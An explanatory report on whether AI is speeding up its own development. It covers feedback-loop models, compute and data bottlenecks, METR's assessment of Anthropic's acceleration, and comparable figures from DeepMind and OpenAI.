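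A toy model measures progress in papers. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, the second needs three papers, which two researchers write in a month and a half. Each later doubling also takes three quarters as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into eight months. If each doubling instead needs three times as many papers as the one before, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress gradually slows.

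A loop that is slowing down can still produce a lot of progress. If the first doubling takes a month and the return to research is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still improves about thirtyfold in under a year. With a return of 3, the loop speeds up, and the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

The feedback loop's starting speed depends on how many AI researchers the available chips can run. Eth and Davidson calculated that the computing power used to train a leading model in 2025 could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it once training ended. But the first AI able to match a top researcher might need thousands of seconds of computing to do what that person does in one second. Ten million copies would then match only a few thousand top researchers.

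Eth and Davidson estimated the return on research by comparing growth in algorithmic efficiency with growth in the number of researchers, drawing largely on Epoch AI's work. Their central estimate for image recognition was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for other fields ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems. These figures leave out some kinds of progress, such as better prompting and new abilities, so Eth and Davidson raised their guess to between 1 and 4. They then cut it to between 0.5 and 2 because all the evidence comes from years when computing power was also growing, and the extra chips may have caused some of the progress.

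That range includes both a loop that fades and one that runs away. Ho and Whitfill reached a similar position in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025). Their estimates for image recognition, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models put a lot of probability above 1 but also extend below it, and they think the available measures of research inputs and outputs are very imperfect.

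In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden estimated about a 60 per cent chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten years. Its size depends heavily on how far software is from the best that is physically possible. To estimate this, they asked people how far efficiency could rise above that of the human brain and had others review the answers. Davidson later accepted that the uncertainty about this limit is much wider than the paper's simulations allowed, which makes a very large explosion more likely than they had calculated.

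### A reproduction number for improvements

An epidemic grows if each infected person infects more than one other. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, applies the same idea to improvements in AI. The reproduction number is

χ × a ÷ σ

Here a measures how strongly a gain in AI's research ability would raise research productivity if nothing limited it. χ (chi) is the share of that gain that remains after testing, review and integration into the next system, and σ (sigma) is the rate at which further progress gets harder. A small improvement grows from one development cycle to the next if the result is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

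Suppose a small gain in ability could raise research productivity by 3 per cent but makes further progress 2 per cent harder. If the laboratory realises half the potential benefit, the reproduction number is 0.75. If better review and testing let it realise 80 per cent, the number rises to 1.2. The laboratory has then crossed the threshold of 1 by making better use of what its AI produces, without a more intelligent model.

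Burtsev's threshold is essentially the same as that of Cunningham and colleagues, but it separates the pace of progress from its tendency to amplify itself. More money, staff or chips speed up the research but also use up the available improvements faster, so they need not change the reproduction number. A loop with a reproduction number slightly above 1 can be hard to tell from ordinary acceleration at first.

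An improvement cannot feed back until the next system is ready, however much research a laboratory does. Even with very fast research, a small gain grows in each development cycle by a factor equal to the reproduction number. If the number is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, the gain can grow at most 2.25-fold in a year. Training time is a large part of that cycle. Eth and Davidson say that training a leading model can take months, but they expect companies to shorten it. If training becomes 30 times more efficient, a company could train in a third of the time and still put ten times as much effective computation into the model. The loop could then keep accelerating as long as training runs could keep getting shorter, although Ord's argument still holds if some minimum length remains.

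Burtsev also shows how a runaway phase could end. In an illustrative version, capability runs from 0 today to 1 at the limit of current methods. The difficulty term σ equals 2 ÷ (1 − capability), so it rises from 2 at the start to 4 halfway and 10 at 0.8. If the feedback stays at 5, the reproduction number starts at 2.5, falls to 1 when capability reaches 0.6, and keeps falling. A major discovery could extend the limit and restart the process.

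Laboratories also learn from each other through publications, shared tools and people who change jobs. Suppose each of two similar laboratories has a reproduction number of 0.7 on its own, and improvements at the other add 0.4. The combined number is 1.1, so the pair can amplify improvements even though neither could alone. A calibration based on a single company would leave out this effect.

### Running out of experiments

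AI researchers have to test their ideas for better training methods, usually on expensive chips. If the supply of chips is fixed, extra researchers may end up waiting for them. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied how easily more thinking can replace experiments, using a measure called the elasticity of substitution. It is above 1 if thinking can readily replace computing power and below 1 if the two are needed together.

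The condition for runaway growth depends on the elasticity of substitution between computing power and research labour. If the elasticity is above 1, computing power sets no lasting limit, and the return to research only has to exceed 1. If it is exactly 1, the return multiplied by labour's share of research has to exceed 1, so a labour share of one third would require a return above 3. If it is below 1, adding labour without more computing power eventually stops helping. Runaway growth then requires ideas to get easier to find as technology advances, in which case human researchers alone could have set off an explosion. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible.

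Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between thinking and computing from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies responded by using far more of it per employee. The resulting elasticity of 2.58 means that thinking and computing are good substitutes. But AI models also grew, so a realistic experiment needed more computation. When Whitfill and Wu instead counted experiments near the size of the leading models, each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, yet the companies still shifted their spending from staff to computing. The estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that thinking can't replace experiments at all.

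The data can't show which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for computing used in research, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used to train models. Under that assumption, the number of full-sized experiments is the same for every company and year, but the second estimate is meant to capture the effect of changes in that number.

Eth and Davidson give several reasons to expect that AI researchers could work around a shortage of computing power. More efficient algorithms reduce the computing needed for an experiment of a given quality. Researchers can also predict the results of large experiments from small ones. OpenAI, for example, forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation. AI researchers could find bugs before a run starts, choose experiments more carefully and stop each one as soon as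 the answer is clear. They could also concentrate on prompts and surrounding software, which need little computing.

In Whitfill and Wu's model, more efficient algorithms do not let a company run more experiments if each experiment has to be close to the size of the best model the company can train, because the algorithms make both more powerful by the same amount. Learning from models a thousandth of the size would allow a thousand times as many experiments, but this is a one-time gain unless AI keeps getting better at predicting how large models will behave from small ones. The disagreement is over whether useful experiments have to grow along with the leading models. Cunningham and colleagues propose testing this by giving research teams randomly assigned amounts of labour and computing. AI labour would make such a trial cheaper, and it would be cheaper still to survey managers about what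 they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the chips or both.

### Gains that depend on scale

Even when there is enough computing power for experiments, the improvements those experiments uncover may help only in larger training runs. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated the total gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000-fold. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions produced it. They trained small models with and without individual improvements and measured how much each one reduced the computation needed. Together the improvements reduced it by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying their separate effects would have given 21.7. Adding published estimates for the improvements they did not test still left the total below 100.

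The missing gain depended on size. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers, the design behind today's language models, and older LSTM networks at a range of sizes. To reach a modest level of accuracy, the transformer needed about 8 times less computation than the LSTM, and to reach a higher level it needed 29 times less. If that trend holds up to the computation used by a typical notable model of 2023, the transformer's advantage would be 352-fold. Better balancing a model's size against the amount of its training data added another 3.7-fold gain. Together the two changes account for 88 per cent, on a logarithmic scale, of the 3,360-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

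These figures are uncertain because they assume that a trend measured in models with at most 29 million adjustable parameters holds for far larger ones. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had allowed for the same kind of effect in its statistical models of published systems and found it negligible. Controlled experiments are better evidence of what a change does, but Gundlach and colleagues found little earlier work on scaling LSTMs and acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap.

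If they are right, a fixed stock of chips could stall the loop. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals computing power, T, multiplied by the smaller of T and the quality of the algorithms. With T at 10, improving the algorithms from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100, but further improvement adds nothing without more chips. Dependence on scale also undermines the 6.5 in their calibration, which treats better algorithms as equivalent to more computation. If better algorithms had half that effect on a fixed stock of chips, the threshold would double to 0.31.

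One argument is that past progress may understate what is possible on fixed hardware. Researchers expected more chips every year, so they may have found algorithms suited to large scale and had little reason to look for methods that work best on a fixed supply. A laboratory with no new chips would start to look for such methods, as academic groups with small budgets already do. But this is a guess about research that has hardly begun.

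Two other points weaken the objection. Large companies would start with enormous computing power, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the Epoch index, notes that if progress depends on scale, a larger fixed budget may allow much larger gains. Gundlach and colleagues warn that an important invention can look unremarkable in small tests, but they detected the transformer's growing advantage using only small models, by comparing several sizes instead of one. AI researchers could use the same method.

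### When the easy gains run out

The models so far treat AI researchers as more of the same labour. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, assume instead that AI can find some improvements and not others. The improvements are apples on a tree. A robot picks quickly but reaches only the lower branches, while a person is slower and can reach them all. With h as the share of apples within the robot's reach, the share left on the tree is

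h × e^(−human work − robot work) + (1 − h) × e^(−human work)

where each kind of work is spending multiplied by how fast it finds apples. As robot work increases, the first term shrinks towards zero and the second stays the same. If the robot can reach 60 apples out of 100, it soon clears them, and after that a thousand robots pick no more than one. Human effort still removes the same percentage of whatever remains.

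In one model of AI research, a new generation of AI gives a jump in progress and then the old pace returns, which is a serious difficulty for any loop that relies on running more copies. Cunningham and Shetty found this pattern in early 2026. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, left an agent to improve the training of a small language model for two days. It tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, which together made training about 11 per cent faster. All were real improvements that he had missed, but none was a new idea. In a public contest to train a model to GPT-2's level as fast as possible, a training method called Muon, invented by a human, cut the time by 21 per cent, while typical contributions from AI saved about 1 per cent.

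METR researchers later measured the effect directly in the same contest. Agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of extra speed, though their returns diminished much more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues concluded that making AI cheaper to run was not yet adding much to the feedback loop, because more copies would exhaust the same easy improvements.

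The reply is that the robot can grow, because each improvement it finds can go into building the next generation, which reaches higher branches. Suppose there are two apples in every centimetre of height and each apple adds 0.6 centimetres to the robot's reach. Ten more centimetres of reach bring twenty more apples, which add twelve centimetres, and those twelve lead to more than fourteen, so growth sustains itself. If each apple added only 0.4 centimetres, the same ten would lead to eight and then to 6.4, and growth would stop after a further 40 centimetres. The product condition applies here too, and the density of apples just above the robot's reach is one of the links. Nobody knows that density, and it probably differs between parts of the work. Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to do well at improving prompts and surrounding software, where trials are quick and cheap, and to struggle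 with the initial training of large models, where full-size trials are slow and expensive.

Uneven progress can stall the loop. Suppose training has two stages that each use half the computation. If AI cuts one stage's computation to almost nothing, the total falls by about half and can't fall much further until somebody improves the other stage. There is also a limit to how much some parts can improve. For example, code that already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed.

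### Data

Some of the progress credited to better algorithms may have come from better data. *Pretraining Progress Is Mostly Data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compares the models and training text from the time of GPT-2 with those of 2025. GPT-2's public counterpart was trained on about 9 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. By 2025, training datasets drew on the whole internet, and developers used trained classifiers to choose the text most likely to improve a model. Taken at face value, the comparison implies that most progress in initial training came from finding and filtering text, although Patel and Han call that reading naive.

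If this is right, the loop may need data that AI researchers can't produce by thinking harder. An AI might have to see millions of worked examples of a job before it could do that job well, and collecting them could take years or decades. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a shortage of data would slow the process but not stop it from accelerating.

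Much depends on what kind of data is missing. Filtering text is software research, which AI can help with, but Cunningham and colleagues expect better filtering to give mainly a one-time boost. Later stages of training use exercises that developers design, often with automatic checks of the answers, and AI could help design more of them. Some knowledge exists only in the heads and habits of working people, and progress there would depend on somebody recording it, or on algorithms that learn from far fewer examples. People learn their jobs from far less data than today's models need, which suggests that such algorithms are possible. But finding one would probably take the kind of deep idea that AI agents were still failing to produce in early 2026.

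## How much AI speeds up AI research today

The calibration of the loop rested largely on engineers' guesses about how much AI helps them. METR was able to examine Anthropic's own records instead, with staff working at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. On 5 November it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably caused most of this acceleration.

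Many specialists had expected much less. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's team had not expected a large speed-up either. Ideas get harder to find and progress depends on growing computing power, so a company can speed up sharply only if some other input grows a lot.

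### METR inside Anthropic

METR's team did the equivalent of about two and a half people's full-time work over eleven weeks. The team interviewed about fifteen Anthropic staff and saw test scores for unreleased models, along with records of training compute, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and gains in algorithmic efficiency. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), though it got free use of Anthropic's models. The team did not try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's records of what they could do.

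The main figure METR could publish comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The company made about as much progress in that year as in the previous two.

The unreleased models affect this result. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. METR dated such models by when most employees could use them. Anthropic published its own figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR attributes the difference to these newer models. The newer models also make a lasting change in the trend more plausible than a single jump.

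The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The index has no natural unit, so when a new model solves tasks the last one couldn't, the size of the gain depends on an assumption about how much harder those tasks are. Different assumptions gave METR figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. With models from every developer included, the figure fell to 1.4. METR thinks the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models to tests less than its rivals do.

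METR's overall judgement therefore covers a wider range than the interval. The team said it would not be surprised if the true rate were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the old one. That judgement also draws on interviews and non-public evidence.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's compute growth had not sped up enough to explain the change. The team guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026. If AI supplied 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, it alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate.

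METR acknowledged that this share is a guess and thought other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and the company's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. Another researcher said people used to skip some ideas because each took a day or two to program, and that with AI they now run far more experiments.

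In these accounts, AI mostly assists researchers. METR found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. Researchers reported "signs of life", early hints that such contributions might come soon. METR saw no evidence that a shortage of data, ideas or computing power would stop progress over the next twelve months. But it was not confident about this, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

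The timing is consistent with AI having caused the speed-up but doesn't prove it, because the pace of progress has nearly doubled before for another reason. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise 90 per cent faster in April 2024, when AI was of little help to researchers. That was roughly when developers turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and to more reinforcement learning. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and again attributed it to reasoning models. A new training method at Anthropic in late 2025 could have had a similar effect. METR saw Anthropic's estimates of its algorithmic progress, which would help to test this, but could not publish them.

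### What METR could not show

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures of performance, and details about bottlenecks and forecasts. METR was allowed to say that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on it. METR wrote that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

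Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

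Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. One METR team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. It isn't clear which way Anthropic's interests would have pushed the result, because a company that asks for a slowdown may prefer not to look too fast, while one that is about to sell shares to the public may want to look fast.

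The index measures tasks with clear instructions and checkable answers, which are the tasks developers can most easily train a model to do. Success on them is weaker evidence of ability in open-ended research, such as deciding which experiment is worth running. METR lists this among the reasons its estimate may be too high. It says the estimate may also be too low, because there were signs that some growth rates had recently risen further and because the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

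The choice of baseline also matters, because Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly before late 2025. Suppose its score rose by 10 points a year in the baseline period and by 19 afterwards. If 13 points a year would have been normal for the company, the real acceleration is about 1.5-fold rather than 1.9-fold.

### From lines of code to research

Reports about AI at Anthropic also contain numbers much larger than 1.9. They measure different things, but people often treat them as the same. Coding output is the amount of code people produce. Self-reported uplift is how much more people think they get done with AI than without it. Company-wide uplift is how much faster the company's research moves because of AI. The pace of capabilities is how quickly its models improve, for whatever reason.

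Coding output has risen most visibly. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day (that is, added it to the company's shared version) in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The figure had been roughly constant from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started to run code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026, when the models could work alone for longer. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity.

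Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated how large the true gain might be, though not all of his colleagues agree with him. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with coding. In the simplest model, research output is then the square root of code output times the square root of everything else, so eight times as much code gives √8, or about 2.8, times as much research per person.

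The estimated uplift hardly depends on how well extra code can replace other research work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers shift their time to thinking and reading, so an eightfold rise in code output requires AI to have made coding about 23 times faster. The time this frees brings the uplift to 2.75. If code is a good substitute, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, which then needs to be only 4.2 times faster, and the uplift is 3.07. The eightfold rise rules out the case where research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, because code output could then at most double.

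Kwa also gave reasons for a lower figure. AI probably speeds up routine code more than the code that matters most, and after allowing for this, Kwa's estimate of the uplift fell to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also write more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, open-source developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as much code per task when they could use AI, though that estimate is rough. Correcting for this would cut the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold and the uplift to about 2.

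Some of the new code may also be barely useful. Kwa's colleagues at METR have used AI to build a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and to redo a project's entire statistical analysis as a sanity check. Nobody would have written this code by hand. If a tool that would once have taken twenty hours to build now takes one, its maker can truthfully claim a twentyfold speed-up, although the tool may be worth no more than an hour's work. Kwa's central estimate for the uplift from coding agents was about 2.5.

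### What people think AI does for them

Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure in informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji reactions on how much faster AI made them. In October 2026 the average for the most capable internal model was about twelvefold, twice the figure they had given for an earlier model a few months before. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. People gave them with little effort, and an individual's speed is different from the company's. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) makes the same distinction in its account of the polls.

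METR had learned from its own experiment to distrust such answers. In its 2025 trial, METR randomly assigned whether developers could use AI on each task. The developers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but on average it had made them about 20 per cent slower. The slowdown is no guide to late 2026, because the tools dated from early 2025 and part of the effect came from developers' inexperience with them. The more relevant finding is that even experienced programmers can be wrong about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

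METR then tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, but reported in February 2026 that many more developers were declining to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those developers are probably the ones AI helps most, so their absence makes the measured speed-up too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who took part. Some developers ran several AI agents at once, so METR could not reliably measure how long each task took. METR thought AI was likely speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier, but called its data very weak evidence of how much.

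Surveys have partly replaced the experiment. METR's May 2026 survey of a wide range of engineers and researchers found a self-reported uplift of about twofold. In a July 2026 note, METR compared this with the fourfold figure Anthropic had published with Claude Mythos Preview and urged caution with both.

Such figures vary partly because the people reporting them rarely specify what they are comparing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* applies a stricter test, under which a fourfold uplift means that Anthropic would be equally happy with its AI or with employees who had no AI but did all their work, including meetings, reading and thinking, four times as fast. The post concludes that Anthropic had very probably not reached that level in the spring of 2026.

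Companies also use surveys to argue that their models are safe. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report concluded, partly on the basis of a staff survey, that models that automate research posed very little risk of catastrophe. METR reviewed the report and thought the survey provided little evidence, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the wording of the questions could sway the replies. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the report overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before fully automating it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, mainly because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

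### Why doubling progress takes much more than doubling labour

Even a perfect measure of how much faster people work would overstate how much faster the company's research goes, because research also needs chips. Suppose labour and computing power matter equally, so that progress is the square root of labour times the square root of computing power. If AI doubles what the staff can do and the number of chips stays the same, progress rises by a factor of √2, or about 1.4. To double progress, the staff would have to get four times as much done.

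The result depends on how much weight labour has in research. Kwa cites a formula of Greenblatt's that gives labour a weight of 0.55 and computing power 0.45, so labour has to speed up about 3.5-fold to double the rate of progress. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, has put the figure at about tenfold, which matches the same formula with a labour weight of 0.3. Researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of developing a model, which suggests a weight between these two.

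| Weight of labour | Progress if labour speeds up 2-fold | Progress if labour speeds up 12-fold | Labour speed-up needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 1.5-fold | 3.9-fold | 3.5-fold |
| 0.50 | 1.4-fold | 3.5-fold | 4-fold |
| One third | 1.3-fold | 2.3-fold | 8-fold |
| 0.30 | 1.2-fold | 2.1-fold | 10-fold |

These figures hold only if extra labour can always make up for some of the missing chips. If it can't, as in one of Whitfill and Wu's estimates, no amount of extra labour would double progress on a fixed stock of chips.

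The same formula also gives the labour speed-up implied by METR's result. If AI alone raised Anthropic's pace 1.7-fold, labour must have sped up about 2.6-fold with a weight of 0.55, or 5.9-fold with a weight of 0.3. The 2.6-fold figure is close to Kwa's estimate from the code. The twelvefold speed-up from the Slack polls would fit only if labour's weight were even lower than Cotra's figure implies, or if staff now work twelve times faster but on less important tasks. The inputs are too rough to decide between these explanations.

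Anthropic's account of its overall speed-up from AI changed during 2026. In April it said that AI was "well short of" doubling its progress, and that the gain came mostly from engineering rather than research judgement. In July Kwa calculated from the code figures that the gain was about 1.8-fold, and thought that a doubling could come in the next year or so. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

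The private version of the August report was less definite. It put the central estimate just below two and said the company might already have passed two, though Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra went further, writing that, from her reading of METR's assessment and Anthropic's safety policy, the threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed.

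### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing power and organisational investment.

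Capabilities can improve at a steady pace even when AI produces a lot of code. If most of the extra code has little value, or if a shortage of chips holds up experiments, AI could write nearly all the code without making models improve any faster. AI might also be helping a good deal while ideas get harder to find, so that progress would have slowed without it. We can't tell these cases apart from the steady trend alone.

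A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, gave a different account. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) covers an interview in which he called recursive self-improvement, in the broad sense of AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. He may have had newer models in mind than the October report did. His statement is weaker evidence than the index, because he was giving his opinion of the causes and the report had measured a trend, but he would have seen any change before the public did.

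OpenAI published a different kind of record on 22 November. Most of a language model's training, called pretraining, is learning to predict text. The model gives a probability to each possible next token, and its loss, also called log-perplexity, is low if it gave high probabilities to the tokens that came next. If the logarithm is natural, a loss of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37 per cent for the right token, and a loss of 0.76 to 47 per cent.

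Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the company was releasing these figures because he wanted developers to adopt the measure as a shared yardstick for safety rules. He judged that this outweighed the drawback of showing competitors where OpenAI stood. Anthropic had weighed the same two considerations and withheld its figures.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws, the formulas that predict loss from a model's size and the amount of its training data, would suggest a slowdown.

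The factor of seven depends a lot on the slow years before it. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. At the older trend's rate, a drop that large would take more than three and a half years. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss then hardly changed until GPT-5.2, almost three years after GPT-4. The old trend therefore averages one sharp drop and a long plateau, and any new progress looks like a large acceleration compared with the plateau.

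Part of the plateau may come from how it was measured. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict, and unless OpenAI corrected for this, the newer models would look worse than they are. The company admits that its test sample is small, and Toby Ord has worried that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible. The fall in 2026 spans several models, so a quirk in one model can't explain the whole fall.

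OpenAI attributes the faster fall mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to automation, though it says AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. METR, by contrast, judged that AI deserved most of the credit at Anthropic and that faster growth in compute deserved none. The two companies may really differ, but the judgements also come from different sources. OpenAI was explaining its own results, while METR was an outside group weighing evidence it mostly can't publish.

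A sevenfold faster fall in pretraining loss also doesn't mean that OpenAI's models are improving seven times as fast overall. Mowshowitz notes that nearly all of the company's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from later stages of training and from reasoning models, which pretraining loss doesn't measure. By that measure, OpenAI would have made almost no progress in the period when Epoch AI found that capabilities were speeding up.

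## From faster AI to faster science and technology

Faster progress in AI speeds up another field only if the newer models are better at the work that field needs and a shortage of that work is holding the field back. Anthropic may be improving its models about twice as fast as before, but that does not make biology or engineering move twice as fast.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish AI's narrow capabilities, which help it find better algorithms, from its broad ones, which raise economic output. The core feedback loop needs only the narrow kind, so AI research could keep accelerating while the rest of the economy grew at its old pace.

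How much AI speeds up a field depends heavily on how easily a computer can check an answer. If an AI rewrites a program to run faster, developers can time it within minutes, so they can give AI millions of such exercises and reward the successes. Finding out whether a new way of teaching children to read works may take years, and people may still disagree about the result. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect an early acceleration to be strongest in software, games and mathematics. They think it could also bring breakthroughs in computational chemistry while progress in messier fields stayed slow. They acknowledge that dividing fields this cleanly is a strong simplification.

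Progress in broad capabilities can slow even while algorithms improve at an accelerating rate. Suppose each doubling of algorithmic efficiency raises the growth rate of efficiency by 20 per cent, so the loop sustains itself, but weakens the effect of efficiency on broad capabilities by 30 per cent, because those capabilities depend more and more on data that nobody has collected. After each doubling, broad capabilities grow 1.2 × 0.7, or 0.84, times as fast as before.

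Progress on a narrow task could also be useful elsewhere. An AI trying only to improve a benchmark score might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning while people use it. Such an algorithm would help with almost any kind of work. It is unclear whether AI will find one soon, since agents in early 2026 were good at making small improvements but poor at coming up with deep ideas.

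Most scientific projects mix work AI does well with work it does badly. *Automating the Practice of Science* (Musslick, Bartlett and colleagues, 2024) lists four things that make a scientific task hard to automate: poor or inaccessible information, too many possibilities to search, a need for complicated equipment, and a goal that nobody can define precisely. Fitting an equation to clean data has none of these problems, but choosing a research question depends on colleagues' opinions, news and funding, and recording from a living brain takes delicate equipment.

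### What the slow steps do to the whole

If AI does half of the work in a 100-day project 100 times faster, that half takes half a day and the rest still takes 50 days, so the project is about 2 times faster. If AI does 90 per cent of the work 100 times faster, the project takes 10.9 days and is about 9 times faster. Computer engineers call this limit from the remaining work Amdahl's law.

| Share of the work AI speeds up | AI does it 10 times faster | AI does it 100 times faster | AI does it instantly |
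|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8-fold | 2.0-fold | 2-fold |
| 90% | 5.3-fold | 9.2-fold | 10-fold |
| 99% | 9.2-fold | 50-fold | 100-fold |

In the top row, a tenfold improvement in the AI makes almost no difference to the project. Having the AI do more of the work matters much more. When AI speeds up its share of the work 100-fold, raising that share from 90 to 99 per cent makes the project more than five times faster again. A field could therefore gain little from years of better AI and then speed up abruptly once AI could do the last few steps.

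In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) applies this reasoning to the whole economy. He points out that a desktop computer gives its user 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, yet people are not 100 million times more productive. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert or which hypothesis to test. Jones calls such steps weak links, because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. His example is the space shuttle Challenger, which a faulty seal destroyed although nearly everything else on board worked.

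Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, put numbers on the argument for the American economy. They assume that tasks replace each other poorly, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3. If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of the economy, and nothing else changed, output would rise by a factor of

(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(ε ÷ (1 − ε))

where ε (epsilon) is the elasticity. Software makes up about 2 per cent of the economy, so infinitely productive software would raise output by less than 1 per cent. Infinite productivity in a third of the economy, or about half of all paid work, would raise output by less than a fifth.

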